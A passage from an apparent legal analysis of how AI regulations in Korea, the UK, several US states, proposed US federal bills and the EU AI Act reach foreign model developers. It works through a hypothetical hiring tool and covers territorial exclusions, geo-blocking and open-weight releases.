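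The employer has no such duties. Park (2026) explains in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the responsible South Korean ministry used its implementing rules to exclude businesses that merely use AI from the regulated group and move their duties to developers and distributors. Park objects that these suppliers must now protect sophisticated customers who often control how the system operates. The objection applies well to hiring, where the employer decides how much weight to give a ranking.

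A foreign company without an address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year,
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year,
- more than one million Korean users a day on average over the last three months of the previous year, or
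- an earlier fine for disobeying a corrective order under the Act.

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary. Neither summary limits the revenue figures to sales in Korea. If worldwide revenue counts, a Canadian developer with $7 million of AI revenue worldwide would need a representative as soon as the Act applied to it, even if it had only a handful of Korean customers. A fairly small AI company could meet the second condition, so IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* is right only about the first and third conditions when it argues that the thresholds spare all but the largest technology companies.

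The thresholds decide only who must appoint a representative. A foreign company below all of them can still fall under Article 4(1) and have to meet the other duties. Fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry has suspended most investigations and fines for at least a year. According to Digital Today, OpenAI says it will appoint a representative as required.

### The United Kingdom

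The UK has no general AI statute. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers some AI services, and the jurisdictional phrase is that a service "has links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it meets any of three conditions:

- it has a significant number of UK users,
- the UK is one of its target markets, or
- people in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it presents a "material risk of significant harm" to people there.

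The second condition is the targeting test. The third is the access test with an added requirement of harm, so that the law doesn't cover every website that can be opened in the UK. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the harm must come from content that users put on the service or that a search returns.

The Act also covers only certain kinds of service, and this matters more for AI than the link does. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) summarises the position of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that a chatbot falls under the Act if it works as a user-to-user or search service or publishes pornographic content. Many standalone chatbots are therefore outside it.

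Gordons' *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024) gives examples of user-to-user services from an earlier Ofcom letter, such as a group chat where people share text or images that a chatbot made, or a site where users create chatbots for others. A search service lets people search more than one website or database, so an assistant that searches the web can qualify. MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* reports that Ofcom has admitted assistants such as ChatGPT are in a grey area. In February 2026 the government said it would legislate to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

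The hiring tool in Manchester falls outside the Act because recruiters only upload CVs and receive a ranking. They do not see other users' content or search the web. The Singapore company has a UK customer but does not provide a regulated service. Neither does the Canadian developer if its API offers only the bare model. If the API also offered an assistant with web search, the developer might be providing a search service, and its UK user numbers and target markets would then matter. For the rejected applicant, the relevant UK laws are the Equality Act 2010 and data-protection law.

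### California, New York and Colorado

The United States has no general federal AI statute. Among the states, California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models, while Colorado regulates the use of automated tools in important decisions about people.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition of a frontier developer does not refer to California or to a sale. Most of the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates.

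Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and report the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, whether or not it has released them. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new model. The law defines deploying as making the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers access through an API.

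If the employer is in San Francisco, SB 53 does not apply to the Singapore company, because that company has trained no frontier model. Read literally, the law applies to the Canadian developer if its model is above the compute threshold, even if nobody in California uses the model. A court would probably not apply it that broadly, because California courts presume that state statutes do not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended them to, and SB 53 does not clearly state that intent.

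The territorial clause in New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, which enacted them in March 2026. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops an earlier ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and replaces a compute-spending threshold with California's $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

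New York's clause combines a location test ("developed" and "operating") with something closer to an access test ("deployed"). If the Canadian developer opens its API to customers in Albany, it deploys the model in New York. If an employer in Albany uses the model only through the Singapore company's tool, it is less clear whether the clause applies, because the developer made the model available to a company in Singapore and the model runs in Virginia. "In part" might cover the use in Albany, but that would be a broad reading of the phrase.

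Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered developers and deployers "doing business in this state" and protected Colorado residents from discrimination by high-risk systems. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the mandatory impact assessments. Developers must give their customers technical documentation, and businesses that use the tools must tell people about them and explain adverse decisions. Jurisdiction still depends on "doing business" in the state.

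"Doing business in Colorado" doesn't exactly match any of the four tests. The law requires more than access, since an isolated sale may not count as doing business, but less than strict targeting, since a company can do business in the state without having aimed at it in particular. The Singapore company probably does business in Colorado if it has a continuing contract with an employer in Denver. The employer certainly does, so it has duties of its own, unlike its counterpart in Seoul. The Canadian developer probably has no duties, because its only customer is in Singapore and it supplies a general model, not a hiring tool.

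### The constitutional limit on state laws

The Constitution may also limit a US state's power to regulate a developer outside the state. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and courts infer from it a limit on what states may do when Congress has not acted. This limit is separate from personal jurisdiction, which determines whether a court in the state can hear a case against the developer.

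The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mostly burdened farmers who could not vote there. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders, though they did not argue that California had favoured its own farmers.

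The Supreme Court rejected that argument. Justice Gorsuch wrote that many ordinary state laws affect conduct elsewhere, and that the earlier cases the producers relied on were decided on the basis of discrimination against out-of-state business. The Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which a plurality objected to an Illinois takeover law because it directly regulated transactions that took place wholly outside Illinois and involved people with no connection to the state.

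The producers also argued that the law failed the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) because its burden on commerce was clearly excessive compared with its benefits to Californians. They lost on this too, by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed on why. Some justices thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden, and others thought judges cannot weigh economic costs against moral benefits. Six of the nine would still let courts apply the *Pike* test to laws that do not discriminate.

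Colorado's law is fairly safe under *Ross* because it concerns decisions about people in Colorado by companies that do business there. New York's is too when a developer sells access to customers in the state. Like the pork producers in *Ross*, the developer can accept the state's conditions or leave the market, and publishing a safety framework costs much less than rebuilding barns. The strongest *Pike* argument is that fifty states might each set different deadlines and formats. So far the differences are modest, and a developer that reports within 72 hours can usually comply with both New York's and California's laws.

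The case for jurisdiction is weakest when SB 53 is applied to a developer with no Californian staff, servers or customers. California's pork law set a condition on sales within the state, whereas SB 53 imposes duties on developers for training a model anywhere. Applied to the Canadian developer, it would look more like the Illinois takeover law. The largest American developers can hardly object to jurisdiction on this ground, since most of them have offices or customers in California.

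A Canadian developer, unlike an American one, can also argue that the law interferes with federal policy on foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because it could prevent the federal government from speaking with one voice on foreign trade. The Court has since applied that reasoning more cautiously, and a duty to publish documents is a smaller obstacle to diplomacy than a tax on property that Japan also taxes.

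These arguments matter only while Congress has not legislated on the subject, because it could override the state laws or authorise them. Park recounts that the Trump administration sought a ten-year block on state AI regulation in a 2025 budget bill, and that the Senate passed the bill without it. In December 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, including on interstate-commerce grounds.

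### The federal bills

In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three main proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest trigger, since it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Because this rule covers supply, it would raise the same question as the EU's market terms, namely whether a developer in Toronto releases a model in the United States by opening an API to American customers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, attaches more of its duties to the developer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is practical only where the United States can send them.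 It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so either a release or a harm could trigger the law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would still let the government block a dangerous model.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, deals with territory more directly. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce unless they take part in a federal testing programme. Foreign commerce includes trade between the United States and other countries, so the requirement would cover a Canadian developer that sells API access to an American company. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

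### How common each test is

The table shows how each of the six laws in force or enacted would apply to the hiring tool if the employer were in that law's jurisdiction and its recruiters logged in from there. For California and New York, the Canadian developer's model is assumed to be above the compute threshold.

| Law | Trigger | Nearest test | Singapore company | Canadian developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
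| China, interim measures | "services to the public in the [mainland] PRC" | Access, for the public only | Depends on whether employers are "the public" | Outside, unless its API is open to the public there |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "affect the domestic market or users" | Output, in a wider form | Covered | Probably outside if the effect must be direct |
| UK, Online Safety Act | "has links with the United Kingdom" | Targeting, or access with many users or a risk of harm | Outside, wrong kind of service | Outside, unless it offers something like web search |
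| California, SB 53 | "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | None in the text | Outside | Covered by the wording, doubtful without a link to California |
| New York, RAISE Act | "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state | Location or access | Outside | Covered if it serves New York customers directly |
| Colorado, 2026 law | "doing business" in the state | Between access and targeting | Covered | Probably outside |

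Access is the most common test, but legislators rarely use it alone. China counts only access by the public, the UK adds user numbers or a risk of harm, and New York applies the test only to very large models. These limits partly serve the same purpose as targeting in European consumer law, because they exclude a supplier with a few incidental customers. Only the UK's Act names targeting, as one of three alternative tests.

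None of the six laws uses the EU's phrase about output "used in the Union". South Korea's comes closest, but it is vaguer because an effect on a market is harder to locate than a document. Location is rarely a condition for applying these laws, although it matters for enforcing them. No law in the table exempts a developer because its servers are abroad, and New York's word "operating" may cover a Canadian model just because it runs on a server in the state.

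Only California and New York regulate developers whether or not they supply a model, and New York still requires the model to have some connection with the state. Korea comes close, with safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, but it defines an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides AI", so a company that supplies nothing is not covered. A law triggered by supply applies too late if the danger arises during training or while a developer uses its own model. But a law that applies earlier cannot rely on a sale, which would normally connect a foreign developer to the territory, and California's law does not specify another connection.

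## Whether a developer can keep its model out of a market

The EU's duties on general-purpose models depend on whether the model is supplied in the EU, so a developer can in principle avoid them by not supplying it there. But other companies may offer products in the EU that use the model. In the hiring example, the Canadian developer has no customers in Europe, but its customer in Singapore does.

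### The Commission's rule

A developer may first supply its model to a company outside the Union, which then builds the model into a system that it sells or puts into service in the Union. Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market at that moment and the developer as the model's provider, even though another company made the sale.

An exception applies to a developer that has ruled out, "in a clear and unequivocal way", distributing the model in the Union, using it there and building it into systems intended for that market. If another company builds the model into such a system anyway, that company becomes the provider of both the model and the system. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act.

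Neither the Act nor its recital 97 mentions such an exclusion. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the consultation paper with the final guidelines, lists the scenario among the changes. In a footnote, the Commission refers to the definition of making available, which requires supply "for distribution or use on the Union market". The Commission probably reasons that a developer supplies its model for use in the Union if it sells without territorial limits, but not if it excludes the Union.

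That is a fair reading of the definition, and it explains why the developer's position changes, but not why the Singapore company becomes the provider. Under Article 3(3), the provider of a model is someone who develops it or has it developed. The Singapore company did neither, since it only bought access to a model that the Canadian developer had made for its own purposes. If the Commission fined the company as a model provider, the company could challenge the fine on that wording, and non-binding guidelines would be a weak defence.

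An exclusion also has to cover the whole model. If the developer sells API access directly to a software company in Lyon, the model is already on the Union market and the developer is its provider, regardless of its contract with the Singapore company. A model is placed on the market only once, so a clause the developer adds after the hiring tool has reached France comes too late for that model, although it could work for the next one.

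### The hiring tool, with and without an exclusion

If the developer's contract with the Singapore company has no territorial clause, the developer becomes the provider of a model on the Union market when the company gives the recruiters in Lyon their logins. By then it should have appointed an authorised representative in the Union, although it may not have known the sale was coming. The Singapore company has duties only for its tool, and the Act requires the developer to give the company information about the model.

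Suppose the contract forbids the customer to offer the model, or anything built on it, in the EU, and the developer sells to nobody there. The Singapore company sells the tool to the French employer anyway. In the Commission's view, the Singapore company is now the model's provider, even though it can access the model only through an API.

| Duty of a model provider | What the Singapore company could do |
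|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | Test the model through the API, but not describe how the developer trained it |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Pass on what the developer publishes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Write one, though the developer chose and collected the training data |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Guess from the developer's own publications |
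| Appoint an authorised representative in the Union | Appoint one |
| For a model with systemic risk, notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Run some evaluations and report incidents it hears of, but not secure servers in Virginia that it does not control |

The company may not know whether the duties in the last row apply, because those duties usually depend on how much computation the developer used to train the model.

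The developer has most of the missing information, but excluding the market removes its duty to share it, because the Act requires only providers to inform the companies that build on their models. The Singapore company would also be asking the developer for help with a sale that broke their contract.

A company that changed the model would be in a better position. Under recital 109, someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification. The Commission also gives modifiers a substitute threshold to use if they cannot find out or estimate the original training compute. The guidelines make neither concession for a company that leaves the model unchanged. Read literally, they impose heavier duties on that company than on one that modifies the model, which the Commission can hardly have intended.

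*General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, advises that a company that builds on a model without changing it substantially remains only a system provider. That is correct unless the developer has excluded the EU from the model's market.

### Exclusions in practice

Meta makes the parameters of its Llama models available for download, but its licences exclude some users in the EU from the multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, the licence rights for these models "are not being granted" to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies that have their "principal place of business" there. These individuals and companies may still be "end users of a product or service" that contains such a model.

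Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that, under the exception, a company with its principal place of business outside the EU may build a product on these models and distribute it in the EU. A foreign subsidiary of a European group may do so too, as long as no affiliate in the EU takes part. A non-EU company may also have developers in its EU office do the work.

Meta's licence does not meet the Commission's standard, because it allows the integration that a developer would have to rule out. Suppose the Singapore company used Llama 4 to read scanned CVs and sold the tool to the employer in Lyon. Meta would still be the model's provider, leaving aside the transitional period and the Act's treatment of open models. The clause stops European companies from building on the model, but Europeans can still use the products that others build with it.

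Meta also restricted downloads. After the release of Llama 3.2, Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded a notice on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, reports that the July 2026 terms for Meta's hosted service, renamed the Meta Model API, dropped the EU prohibition on multimodal access.

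Developers also delay releases in Europe without writing anything into a licence. The research organisation GovAI examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. According to its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU relative to the United States, and 7% in the UK. For Meta alone, the EU figure was about 26%.

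The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data-protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them, but this is weak evidence about the Act's eventual effect, because its rules on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Many such delays would not keep a model off the Union market under the Commission's rule. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after it reached the United States, but API access opened in both at the same time. If the Act's rules had applied then, API access alone would have counted as placing the model on the market.

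Some developers release their strongest models only to selected users, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported a three-month wait in Europe. A developer that gives a model to a dozen American partners without mentioning Europe has not clearly excluded Europe. If a partner built the model into a product and sold it in Lyon, the developer would become the model's provider.

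API suppliers' country lists come closer to the Commission's standard, although the large American suppliers use them to exclude places outside the EU. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries its API supports, and a customer risks its account by "accessing or offering access" to the service anywhere else. A list that omitted all 27 member states would clearly exclude direct customers there. Whether it covered the Singapore company would be less clear, because that company might reasonably think it offers employers a ranking and not access to the API.

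Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* deal with this better, because they bind "Customer and its Users" to the list of supported regions. If France were off the list, the Singapore company would break the terms by letting recruiters in Lyon use the model through its tool.

Anthropic added a limit based on ownership in September 2025. The company explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that businesses from places such as China had kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. It now refuses any organisation more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. An ownership limit makes sense if the concern is who controls the customer, but it would not keep a model off the Union market, because that depends on where people distribute and use the model. A software company in Lyon with an American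 owner is on that market, while a French group's branch in Montreal may not be.

### What makes an exclusion effective

The guidelines require an exclusion to be clear and unequivocal but do not specify whether it has to be effective. If a developer excluded the Union in one sentence of its terms but kept invoicing customers in Lyon, the exclusion would hardly be unequivocal, and the direct sales would make the developer the model's provider anyway. It is harder to decide how much a developer that wants to stay out has to do.

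Account checks are the easiest step after the terms. A developer already collects billing addresses and tax numbers, and can refuse customers whose details are from the EU. This stops most open purchases by European companies, but not purchases by the Singapore company, whose Singaporean details are genuine. To catch such a customer, the developer would have to find out where it sells its own product, which the developer could often do by checking the customer's website.

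A developer can also block requests from internet addresses in the EU, but this can lock out customers from other countries and miss people in the EU who use a VPN. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that a customer from a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one, and may still see the error after returning. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that people in China can still reach American chatbots with a VPN despite official blocks.

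In *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting and Others* (2026), a copyright case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered whether a VPN defeats a territorial block. A Belgian association had published a scholarly edition of Anne Frank's diary on its website. The diary is in the public domain in Belgium but under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037, as explained in *CJEU rules on geo-blocking and VPN use in Anne Frank copyright case* (2026) by De Brauw, a law firm that represented the defendants.

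The site blocked visitors from the Netherlands and asked users to declare that they were in a country where the work was free of copyright, according to Mondaq's *Anne Frank Fonds case AG opinion on copyright territoriality and borderless technology*. The copyright holder argued that the publication still reached the Netherlands because Dutch readers could get in with a VPN.

The court disagreed. Publication does not infringe Dutch copyright if the blocking is effective, and blocking can be effective even if some users get around it with a VPN. CMS's *Geo-Blocking, VPNs and Territorial Reach* adds that the block must be "state of the art".

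The judgment interprets copyright law, not the AI Act, but its reasoning carries over fairly well to direct customers. If a developer refuses French billing details and blocks French addresses, it should not become a provider because a company in Lyon pretended to be in Montreal. Even this is not certain under the guidelines, because the exclusion appears only in the passage on models first supplied outside the Union. The passage on supply to a company inside the Union has no exception for a developer whose customer deceived it.

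The comparison does not hold for customers that build products on the model. When a recruiter in Lyon uses the hiring tool, the request reaches the developer from the Singapore company's servers, and nobody has disguised anything. Even modern address blocking has no effect on this traffic. The developer has to rely on its contract, which should require customers to keep their own products out of the Union and to impose the same condition on anyone who resells them.

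Cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon and Google sell access to other firms' models, can apply such conditions. Anthropic's (2024) terms for access to Claude through Google's cloud already limited customers and their users to supported countries. A marketplace can also act quickly on a developer's instruction. When Anthropic withdrew two models under the US government's order in June 2026, it asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Withdrawing a model from Europeans alone would also require identifying which customers are European, but a cloud company can check a customer's country much more easily than each user's nationality, which the June order depended on.

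Routing services make the chain harder to control. A router holds accounts with many developers and sends each customer's request to one of their models, sometimes choosing the model itself by price or availability. The developer sees the router as its customer and may not know who sent the request. A developer can control who resells its service. Anthropic's terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, forbid customers to resell access without Anthropic's express approval.

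If a router sells access in France despite a valid exclusion, the Commission's rule may leave the model without a provider. The rule transfers that role to a company that builds the model into a system and brings that system to the Union. A router only sells access to the bare model, usually under the developer's name. The Commission could treat the router's French customer as the provider if that customer builds a tool on the model, but the customer may never have seen the developer's terms.

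"Clear and unequivocal" is therefore best read as covering what the developer does as well as what it writes. The developer should bind its customers and resellers to the exclusion, refuse direct customers in the EU, and act when it learns of a breach. It should not lose the exclusion because someone evaded reasonable checks. Bartylla proposes a similar limit for outputs, under which a provider must have taken all reasonable steps to prevent their use in the EU.

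### Who should answer for the model

The main criticism of the Commission's exclusion rule is that it moves duties to the company least able to meet them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues for definitions that allow the duties of a system's provider to be considered separately from those of the underlying model's provider. The exclusion rule puts both sets of duties on the system's provider, which has the knowledge to meet only the first set.

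The rule also gives the developer an easy way to avoid the Act. A territorial clause takes almost no effort to write, and the developer still earns money from every request that its Singapore customer sends on behalf of employers in Lyon. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicted more generally that companies would arrange their systems to fall outside the Act while continuing to benefit from the EU market.

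Defenders of the rule can reply that without it, European employers could use a model every day with no company responsible for documenting it. The Singapore company chose to sell in France, profits from those sales and had agreed to the developer's terms. It could also have used another model. By GovAI's count, 89% of the releases it examined reached the EU without delay or restriction relative to the United States, so a company excluded by one developer can usually find an alternative.

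The reply justifies holding the Singapore company responsible for the sale, but not requiring it to write documents that only the developer could write. Product law handles a similar problem more sensibly for importers. A company that imports boilers must check that the manufacturer has tested them and prepared the technical file, and may not sell them otherwise, but it doesn't have to write the file itself.

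The Commission's rule already works like a ban, because a company that cannot describe a model's training cannot lawfully sell a product built on it. Requiring companies to obtain the developer's documents or stay off the market would have the same effect and be easier to understand.

The Commission could instead limit the Singapore company's duties to what it can find out, as it does for companies that modify a model. On its own, that would make the exclusion more attractive to developers. A developer could write one, let its customers sell in Europe and leave small companies to publish what little they know.

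Lighter duties for the customer would be safe only if a developer that knows about sales in the Union and does nothing remains the provider. A support request about errors in French CVs might only give the Canadian developer a reason to ask questions. But if the developer read the Singapore company's announcement of new clients in Lyon and kept the account open, it could no longer rely on its exclusion.

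## Whether publishing open weights places a model everywhere

Suppose the Canadian developer closes its API and uploads the model's weights, or parameters, to a website where anyone can download them. The Singapore company downloads them to its own machines and runs the hiring tool there. The developer no longer has an account for the company, bills it or sees its requests.

When a developer publishes open weights, the customer receives a copy of the model, so the objection that nothing changes hands, which applies to API access, no longer applies. The model can run wherever someone has the hardware, so the location of the developer's servers no longer matters. The developer also cannot cut anyone off. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours in June 2026, but a developer that has published weights can only delete the download page, and copies already downloaded keep working.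 Apache 2.0, a common open licence, is irrevocable, so a developer that uses it cannot withdraw its permission either.

### Whether a download is an import

An English copyright case allows a direct comparison of the two forms of supply. Stability AI, an English company, let people download the weights of most versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face. It also offered the model through an API and a website called DreamStudio, both of which ran on servers outside the UK. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, alleged that Stability had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures.

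Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK. It relied instead on the import rule in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. A person who imports or distributes an "article" infringes copyright if the article is an infringing copy and the person knows or has reason to believe that it is. An article from abroad is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

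In the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's argument that an article has to be a physical object. UK copyright law treats electronic storage of a work "in any medium" as copying, so a copy in cloud storage can be an infringing copy and therefore an article. She accepted that downloading a model onto a computer in the UK was importation, and thought there might have been millions of such downloads. But remote access through DreamStudio and the API could not infringe under these rules, because users never received a copy and all the computing took place abroad.

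Getty still lost this claim because the weights had never contained a copy of its pictures, so the judge's finding on downloads did not affect the outcome. She made it in case a higher court disagreed with her about what counts as a copy.

The judge's distinction between downloads and hosted access also applies only to this part of copyright law. Getty partly won its trade mark claim, because some generated images carried its watermarks. On that claim, she noted that Stability could be liable for offering the model through DreamStudio or an API, even though the servers were abroad.

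In December 2025, the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* because the point was new and reasonable lawyers could differ on it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects that, if Getty wins, the ruling will cover only the downloadable versions. That would give Stability a way round it, because a developer could train a model abroad, keep the weights there and sell access to people in the UK.

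The appeal court could also dismiss Getty's claim for a different reason. Stability relied on parliamentary debates to argue that an article must be tangible. If the court accepted this argument, a download would not be an import under the 1988 Act.

The AI Act has no import rule for models, so the case is only an analogy, but it shows why open weights are easier for a regulator to cover. A downloaded model runs on a machine in the territory. To cover a hosted model, the European Commission needs recital 97, which explains that access can be supply.

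### The upload and the uploader

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list a first upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" as an example of placing a model on the market. On this wording, the upload counts even if nobody in the EU downloads the model. The developer that uploads the model is its provider. The repository is not, because it has neither developed the model nor had it developed, as the Act's definition requires. If several people or organisations build a model for a joint project, the Commission usually regards the project's coordinator as the provider, though it may be the project itself.

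It can be hard to tell who is responsible for uploading a model's weights. A research group at a Munich university published the first versions of Stable Diffusion on its own pages. Stability had donated the computing power, announced the release and linked to the pages, and its chief executive had written to a potential investor about "our" model. The High Court still held that Stability was not responsible for those uploads, finding that the two had collaborated but the researchers controlled their own pages.

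The AI Act might attribute such a model differently. The English judge said that even commissioning the work would not have made Stability directly liable, but under the Act, a company that has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name is the provider. A company that pays for a model therefore cannot avoid being the provider just by having a contractor upload it, although a donor with no say over the release probably would not be the provider.

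### Universities and hobbyists

A supply counts only if it takes place in the course of a commercial activity. A free release can still be commercial, so a company that gives its weights away to attract customers or staff is still covered. Under the Blue Guide, occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists are normally outside a business context, but a non-profit body can act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies products and why.

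A university laboratory that publishes one model to accompany a paper is therefore probably not placing it on the market. The European Commission's choice of threshold supports this. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines used 10^22 training operations as the rough criterion for a general-purpose model, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission explains in a footnote that its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and were unrepresentative of the models that should be in scope. The footnote concerns the threshold, though, and does not exempt a university that trains a larger model.

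The Act separately excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, lists research models among those with full or partial exemptions. A laboratory that lets anyone use its weights commercially will find it hard to rely on this exclusion. The Munich group's licence allowed commercial use, although the group advised against building products on the weights without further safety measures.

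Suppose a university releases a model non-commercially, and a company then sells a product built on it in France. The company did not develop the model, and the university did not place it on the market, so under the Act's definitions the model may have no provider. This would conflict with the Commission's aim that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply. A company could exploit the gap by funding a university's computing and building on the resulting model, as long as it did not control the work so closely that it "had the model developed".

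Few hobbyists can afford to train a model with 10^23 operations. They are more likely to repost someone else's weights, and reposting an unchanged copy of a model already on the market does not place it on the market again. A person who changes the weights can become the provider of a new model.

### A repository aimed at no country

The targeting test seems to favour the uploader. A repository page can be opened from anywhere and is often in English. It lists no prices, and the developer collects no billing addresses or VAT numbers, which were the most useful evidence for an API. An uploader could rely on *Pammer*, which held that being accessible in a country is not enough to show targeting, and read "for direct download on the Union market" as covering only uploads meant for people in the Union.

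But a repository page delivers the product itself, whereas the page in *Pammer* only advertised a voyage and left the trader free to decide whom to deal with. In *L'Oréal v eBay* the court gave particular weight to where a seller is willing to deliver, and a developer that lets anyone download its weights under a worldwide licence is willing to deliver to users in the Union. The two tests should therefore give the same result for an ordinary upload to an international repository, and the model is on the Union market.

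Making a model downloadable in the EU may not always place it on the Union market. A Korean company might post a model documented only in Korean on a Korean repository and have no business in Europe. Someone in Lyon can download it, but little suggests that the company meant it for use there. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment in line with the Blue Guide, which leaves room to treat this model as outside the Union market. A page that advertises the model's results in Polish, or links to a paid service with prices in euros, would suggest that the company did mean it for use in the Union.

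Publishing weights does not bring a developer under every jurisdiction's AI law. California's SB 53 counts making a frontier model available to others for copying or modification as deployment, so a public upload qualifies. China's generative AI measures cover services to the mainland public. A file on a repository is hard to describe as a service, so the measures apply more naturally to a company that runs the model for the Chinese public. Britain's Online Safety Act also covers services, so weights alone would generally fall outside it.

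### What the exemption removes

A developer that publishes weights under a free and open-source licence is still a provider under the AI Act, but with fewer duties. It does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model (Article 53(2)). A provider outside the EU also does not have to appoint an authorised representative there (Article 54(6)). The preamble's reasoning is that a published model with published documentation is already transparent.

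The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the two remaining duties: having a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightholders who have reserved their works, and publishing a summary of the training content. Published weights do not reveal what a developer trained the model on, so publishing them does not replace either duty.

None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". The European Commission's *Recital 104* page gives the legislature's view that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model. That view is sound, because the extra duties include testing the model and reducing its risks, and publishing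 the weights does neither. Publication also makes some risks harder to manage, since the developer cannot correct a fault in copies it does not control.

Losing the exemption matters most for a developer outside the EU. If the Canadian developer trained its model with 10^24 operations, it could publish the weights without appointing a representative in the EU. If it used 10^26 operations, it would have to appoint one before publishing the weights, and would also have to notify the Commission.

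### Licence and payment conditions

To qualify, the licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and enough information on the model's capabilities, limits and technical requirements for others to use it. The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly and defines payment broadly.

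| Term or practice | Exemption |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer or share modified versions on the same terms | Kept |
| Ban on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if proportionate and non-discriminatory | Kept |
| Identity check before download | Kept, unless it unfairly discriminates, for example by country of origin |
| Optional paid support or a premium version beside the free download | Kept |
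| Research or non-commercial use only | Lost |
| Separate licence for companies above a certain number of users | Lost |
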